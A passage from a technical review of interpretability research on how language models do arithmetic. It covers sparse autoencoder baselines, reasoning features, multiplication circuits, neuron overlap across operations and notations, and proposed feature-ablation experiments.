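*Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the result, includes several defences of SAEs. One commenter blamed the scoring method, noting that the sampled features from random networks all responded to single tokens. Another would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse in quality. A third cited a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which a random one-layer model produced many single-token features but few others that made sense. One commenter, however, was not surprised that SAEs learn features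 of the data instead of the model.

The two sides hold similar views. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as evidence of this.

For arithmetic, the result matters most for features of single numbers. If 36 is a single token, even a random network could provide a feature for it. A feature at the equals sign that depends on both operands is harder to get by accident, but it should also be compared with a random-network baseline, because the base-digit experiment shows that a random network can mix its inputs enough for a probe to read a quotient.

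Another control keeps the language model and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues did this in one of the sanity checks described earlier, an interchange test on facts about cities. As in the carry benchmark, they trained a mask to choose which feature values to swap, here between "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good swap should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. SAEs with completely random decoder directions still scored about 0.6.

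When a mask can choose from more than 70,000 features, a swap may succeed more because of the selection than because of any individual feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general, and they did not test transcoders.

### Reasoning features that respond to particular words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a common method for finding reasoning features, which compares activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text and picks the features that differ most. One of their two reasoning collections consists of worked solutions to 1,000 difficult maths problems, and the other covers general questions. The ordinary text came mainly from the web.

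For each combination of model, layer and collection, Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features and found the words and short phrases that activated each one most. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination, and both extremes occurred with the maths problems.

These percentages include small effects. In the main experiments, 23–66% of features showed a large effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations). Ma and colleagues also inserted the words in several ways and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes small effects easier to find.

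Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples for the features that did not respond to inserted words. For each one, it proposed what the feature detects, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and reworded reasoning text to try to switch it off without changing the meaning. Typical triggers were phrases such as "Let's break down" and "We are given". None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

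The result of zero out of 248 is partly due to a strict standard. The language model had up to ten attempts per feature and made the final judgment. Running the same search on features whose meaning is known would show how often it wrongly rejects a feature. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their method would not detect.

They suggest a reason why SAEs might prefer such phrases. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text is

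$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a recurring word such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies between texts, spread evenly over many other directions. With one dictionary entry per direction, the sparsity penalty shrinks each entry's activation by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that are smaller than this. Take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 directions for $g$. The word keeps 56% of its squared length, while $g$ keeps only about 0.2% on average, because nearly all of its 100 small components disappear.

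By this argument, arithmetic should be easier than reasoning. If $g$ had only two directions, as a single circle does, it would keep about 55%. The model is idealised because it assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, but it suggests that the failure to find reasoning features may not extend to features for numbers.

The inserted-word test would also need to change for arithmetic, because a feature for adding 6 and 9 should respond when someone inserts those digits into a sum. This study used maths problems to find features for reasoning in general, so its results provide little evidence about features for a particular arithmetic step.

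Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features. On a test of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but the largest drop, 24.3 percentage points, is not minimal. That drop doesn't show that the feature takes part in reasoning, because any large disturbance could have the same effect.

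### Controls for an arithmetic feature

Suppose a dictionary has a feature at the equals sign that appears to mean "the total ends in 5". For an untrained baseline, we would give the model random weights, train a new dictionary on the same text, and find the feature in it that best fits the same description. The search has to be equally thorough in both dictionaries, because the best match among 100,000 features can fit well by chance. If the random network's best feature fits almost as well, the original match is not evidence of a learned mechanism. The trained model might still use the feature, since training can make use of something that was there from the start.

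The next control is a set of prompts that break the correlation, as odd first numbers did in the parity example. Sums such as 27+38 would show whether a feature really detects 6 and 9, the mistake that the operand plots revealed in Claude 3.5 Haiku. We could also place 36 and 59 in a list of house numbers, which requires no addition. Leaving out the plus sign is not enough, since the journal citation that activated Haiku's lookup feature also required addition.

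Finally, the feature should act through the route that the explanation gives. An ordinary interchange intervention changes the residual stream for everything that comes later. To test one route, we can change only the input of the component that supposedly reads the feature. If $f$ is the feature's activation and $d$ its decoder direction, that component receives

$$x' = x + (f_{\text{source}} - f_{\text{base}})\,d$$

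and all other components still receive $x$. If the answer changes when every component receives $x'$ but not when this one alone does, the model probably uses the feature through a different route, or through several at once. The experiment also needs a swap that should work along the same route, as the swap of $D$ did in the base-digit networks. Without one, a lack of effect could simply mean that the intervention was too weak.

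## Multiplication, and whether features belong to one operation

Most of the evidence so far comes from addition. Multiplying long numbers requires many more intermediate results than adding them, so a feature could have more roles. Multiplication also lets us ask whether a component that helps with 23+47 helps with 23×47 too.

### Why long products are hard

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then adds the products column by column. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits, counted from 0 at the right. The running sum $\hat{c}_k$ of column $k$ is the total of its digit products plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous column:

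$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here $c_k$ is the digit of the answer. For 23×47, the columns are:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit of the answer | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×7 = 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3×4 + 2×7 = 26 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2×4 = 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
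| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

23×47 is 1081. The 3 in 23 isn't part of the digit product in column 2, the hundreds column, but changing it to a 1 gives 21×47 = 987, so the hundreds digit changes from 0 to 9. When you multiply two four-digit numbers, column 3 contains four products of digits, and the carry into it depends on six more from the lower columns. When you add two numbers, each column contains only one pair of digits, and the carry is never more than 1.

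These dependencies are long partly because a transformer receives the digits as a one-dimensional sequence. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication needs only local steps once the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, and that 321 parameters are then enough. A language model doesn't receive such a grid, so attention still has to combine information from distant digits.

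### A small network that learned to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared two ways of training a two-layer transformer on products of four-digit numbers, written with the ones digit first. The ordinary method used only problems and answers. The network got about 81% of digits right but less than 1% of whole products, and a 12-layer network did no better. This failure may not be universal, since they also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95%.

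The other method, implicit chain of thought, starts with training text that includes the working, such as 48+360=408 for 12×34. Training then removes a few more tokens of the working after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer remain. The two-layer network trained this way got 100% of 1,000 held-out products right.

Bai and colleagues tested which digits each network used by replacing one operand digit at a time and measuring the change in the logit of each answer digit. In the successful network, the low digits of the operands affected the middle digits of the answer, as the school method requires, but many of these effects were missing in the other network.

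Linear probes trained to predict the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ from the second layer, just before its MLP, had much smaller errors on the successful network than on the failed one. The failed network has the same architecture and was trained on the same problems, so it is a useful control for what a probe can achieve by itself. But as in the base-digit networks, accurate decoding doesn't show that later steps use the running sum.

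Attention maps averaged over 1,000 products suggest how the network collects the digits. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit of each number and writes the result at an intermediate position. Before the network writes a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For $c_2$, for example, the position of $b_2$ holds the pairs $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_0, b_2)$. Bai and colleagues describe this as a tree that stores digit products and retrieves them later.

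The maps show where information could come from, but Bai and colleagues did not block these connections to test whether the answer depends on them. The stored quantity is also not yet a product. A head that gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to $a_i$ and the rest to $b_j$ writes approximately

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors it copies for the two digits. All 100 possible outputs form what mathematicians call a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each of two sets. For 3 and 7, the head stores a blend of the two digits, and some later step has to turn it into 21. Bai and colleagues do not identify this step.

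They did not train a sparse dictionary, but one could be misleading here. As with the two kinds of even in the first section, the sparsity penalty is lower for one merged feature than for two separate ones, so it favours 100 features for digit pairs over 20 for single digits. A feature labelled "3 and 7" would look like an entry in a multiplication table, although the head has only put the two digits side by side.

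### How the network represents digits

Bai and colleagues found that the successful network represents digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. In the last layer, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The failed network showed no obvious pattern.

They fitted six functions to the ten digits: a constant, a sine and cosine for each of the periods 10 and 5, and an alternating +1 and −1 for parity. The median $R^2$ was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the output weights of the last MLP and 0.99 for the last layer's activations. Fitting the same six functions to ten random numbers would give an average $R^2$ of 5/9, or about 0.56. The fit for the embeddings is therefore less striking than it looks, but the other two are hard to explain by chance. Adding the remaining waves made every fit perfect, because ten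 independent functions can fit any ten numbers.

The waves may be used more for the additions inside long multiplication than for the multiplications. On a circle with period 10, adding 3 turns every digit by the same 108°. Multiplying by 3 triples each digit's angle, so the size of the turn depends on the digit. If a network uses only this circle, it can rotate all ten points with one matrix, but it can't triple their angles with one. Nobody has tested this explanation on the successful network.

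### What ordinary training missed

During ordinary training, the loss fell to nearly zero first for $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$, and later for $c_2$, but never for $c_3$ to $c_6$. The network probably learned the lowest and highest digits first because the lowest need few products and the highest can usually be estimated from the operands' leading digits.

Bai and colleagues then gave the ordinary training method one additional hint. They attached a linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and penalised its errors in predicting the running sum:

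$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, and $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$. With this term, the two-layer network got 99% of products right without being given the intermediate steps.

The architecture could represent a solution, so this is good evidence that ordinary training failed because it didn't lead the network to collect the right information. It doesn't prove that the network trained with chain of thought uses the running sum. The network with the extra loss developed a similar attention tree, but one of its heads also attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer. Two networks that multiply almost perfectly may therefore do it differently.

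### Neurons shared between operations

We can compare operations in language models by finding the important components for each and counting how many they share. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the four basic operations in Llama-3-8B, using the 3,200 neurons (200 per layer) they had selected for each operation in their work on heuristics. On average across pairs of operations, 54% of the neurons selected for at least one operation in the pair were selected for both.

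They conclude that roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to each operation. But that is approximately the share of the *combined* list that the two operations do not have in common. If $x$ neurons are on both lists, then

$$\frac{x}{6400 - x} = 0.54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 2{,}244$$

so two operations share about 70% of their neurons. Two random selections of 200 from the 14,336 neurons in a layer would share only about 1.4%.

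The same neuron could still do different things in two operations. It could also matter for both without taking part in either calculation. For example, a neuron that raises the score of 56 would matter for both 50+6 and 7×8. Nikankin and colleagues assigned rules to the neurons separately for each operation, but a list of important neurons doesn't show whether a shared neuron has the same rule in both.

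Their results show that the operations share some attention heads but not others. Three heads matter for every operation: one copies the first number to the last position, one copies the second number, and one copies the operator. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads to preserve nearly all of the model's performance, while multiplication needs 20 to preserve 90%. All six of subtraction's heads are among those 20. Addition and subtraction share four heads.

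A stricter selection gives much lower overlaps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that belong to a particular digit position and ranked them by Fisher score, which measures how well a neuron's activation separates groups of prompts. Among the top 50 neurons for each digit in layers 15 to 17, addition and subtraction shared between 2% and 36%. The overlap was highest for the ones digit in layer 17 and lowest for the tens digit in the same layer, where the two operations shared only one neuron even when the comparison allowed up to 1,000. The lists for the tens digit were probably short, so the percentages may understate their overlap. Still, a neuron can be important for two operations without tracking the same digit in both.

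*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) links one attention head to division and another to addition and subtraction. It also reports that masking 99 neurons lowered accuracy on one-digit division by 84.6%. Testing whether these neurons are specific to division would require masking them on the other operations too, because masking neurons that support all arithmetic would also lower accuracy on division.

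### The same operation in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether neurons that help with a problem in symbols, such as "7×8=", also help when the same problem is written in Python code or as a short story. They studied Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards separately for each notation and operation, then kept those that ranked highly in all three notations. In Llama-3-8B, this left 784 neurons for addition, 803 for subtraction, 733 for multiplication and 768 for division.

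Addition and subtraction came close to full performance when only the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer were left unchanged and all other MLP neurons in these layers were set to their average activations. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. Removing only the shared neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of random ones. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the later part of the calculation.

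Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiplication depends heavily on notation. Of 2,520 products with answers below 1,000, it got 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures for addition and subtraction, and 80–85% for multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but results varied more when they came from code. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

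Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures mostly come from different activations in one shared circuit. But the activations they copied may already contain the answer. Their probes can read the answer at the last token from layer 19, and the copied neurons lie in layers 16 and above. A natural control is to copy activations from a problem with different numbers and see whether the model gives that problem's answer. They describe a condition with mismatched numbers, but they discuss results only for matching numbers and random neurons.

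The labels for the neurons' rules agree less across notations than the repairs might suggest. For addition, 53.9% of the labelled shared neurons got exactly the same set of rule types in all three notations, compared with 5.2% when the labels were shuffled. For multiplication, 20.1% did, compared with 2.4% for shuffled labels. A more lenient score, the average overlap between a neuron's rule types in two notations, was 0.76 for multiplication, compared with 0.57 for shuffled labels. The labels therefore agree more than they would by chance, but many neurons that matter in every notation seem to respond to somewhat different patterns in each.

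### Arithmetic and language

A component could also be useful for arithmetic because it is useful for almost everything. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared calculations such as 2×12+3 with language tasks in five models. For each task, they defined the circuit as the 2.5% of connections with the largest estimated effect. They then ran one task's circuit on another task's prompts and gave every connection outside the circuit its value from an altered prompt with a different answer. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the altered prompt, and 1 means it preserves the model's full preference for the right answer.

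These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Its circuit, on calculation | Calculation circuit, on this task | Its circuit, on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in numerals | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Calculation in number words | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Naming a category ("roses, and other flowers") | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
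| Matching a pronoun to a person | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

The circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words can nearly replace each other, which agrees with the neuron results on notation. The calculation circuit also performs poorly on the three language tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate.

The separation is less clear in the opposite direction, when circuits for other tasks are tested on calculation. A circuit for naming categories recovers 0.34, more than half of what the calculation circuit recovers, and a circuit for only spelling out the expression recovers 0.41. Some of the selected connections may therefore carry information that any task with a similar prompt needs. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task, the separation remained in Qwen3-8B,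 and the spelling circuits became less useful for other tasks. Testing random sets of connections of the same size would show how much of the remaining score is specific to either task.

The expressions mix addition, subtraction and multiplication, so this experiment can't separate the operations. It also treats each attention head and MLP as a single unit, even though two tasks can use entirely different neurons in the same MLP.

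### Operator, result and operation features

Published dictionary studies of arithmetic seem to be almost entirely about addition. Haiku's graph for (4+5)×3 includes a multiplication, but it mainly shows how the 9 from the addition reaches the next step. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons only on additions. There are public features with labels about multiplication, but a label can hide several different roles:

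- An *operator feature* indicates which operation the prompt asks for.
- A *result feature* indicates the answer, however the model got it.
- An *operation feature* helps to compute the answer from the operands. An example would be one that combines 7 and 8 in a multiplication and contributes to 56.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, has a GPT-2 small feature that raises the scores of "multiply" and "multiplication". Its SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, where each position contains only information about its own token and position. The feature can't depend on two operands, so it is at most an operator feature. The site also has a Gemma-2-9B feature with an automatic label about the words "Multiply" and "Product", but no score for how well the label fits. A layer 3 feature in Llama-3.1-8B is labeled "arithmetic operations involving multiplication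 and division". Both labels fit an operator feature at least as well as an operation feature.

Four prompts are enough to separate simple versions of these features, along with one that only detects the two operands:

| Prompt | Operator "×" | Result 56 | Operation "7 times 8" | Operands 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×8 | active | active | active | active |
| 7×9 | active | off | off | off |
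| 50+6 | off | active | off | off |
| 7+8 | off | off | off | active |

Many studies of a single operation would miss these distinctions. If every prompt is a multiplication, an operator feature is always active, and a feature for "7 and 8" can't be distinguished from one for "7 times 8". The operand plots for Haiku used only additions, so they can't show whether its lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active on 6×9, where the last digit should be 4. The feature is also active in tables and citations, but those cases involve addition too.

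Swaps can test what the features do. Suppose the base prompt is 3+9=12 and the source is 7×8=56. Swapping the operator early enough should give 3×9=27, which is the answer to neither prompt. Swapping the result should give 56. An operation feature may also push the answer towards 56, so a better test is to remove it from 7×8. This should weaken the result feature for 56 and lower the score of 56, but the same removal should have no effect on 50+6.

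### An experiment across all four operations

Llama-3.1-8B is the natural model for a wider test, because it has public transcoders and researchers have already located a group of addition neurons in it. We would use pairs of numbers for which all four operations give whole, single-token answers, such as 48 and 6, which give 54, 42, 288 and 8. A second set of prompts would use different operations to reach the same answer. For example, 50+6, 60−4, 7×8 and 112÷2 all equal 56.

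For each operation, we would select the features with the largest effect on the answer, remove them, and test the model on all four operations, giving 16 effects in total. If removing the multiplication features harms only multiplication, they are specific to it. If it harms all four operations equally, they probably represent numbers, results or something more general. We would measure the correct answer's lead over the alternatives rather than accuracy, because an operation that the model already finds difficult can lose more accuracy from the same disturbance. As controls, we would remove features with similar activity and decoder length.

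The 28 neurons in layer 18 and their matching features should be tested separately on subtraction and multiplication. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the neurons also help the model count forwards through months, weekdays and hours, but all of those tasks involve addition. The model could subtract in the same planes by rotating in the opposite direction. Rotating by a fixed amount for each operand doesn't work for multiplication, so if the neurons only add, removing them would harm multiplication less than addition. They might still matter for multiplication if the model uses the same planes to represent any result, or if it adds partial products while multiplying.

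A transcoder trained on general text may also have few multiplication features because multiplication is rare in that text. If the first search finds none, we would train a second transcoder on text with many examples of all four operations and repeat the search. We would then compare the new features with MLP neurons to help determine whether the extra data revealed parts of the model or led the transcoder to memorise a multiplication table.
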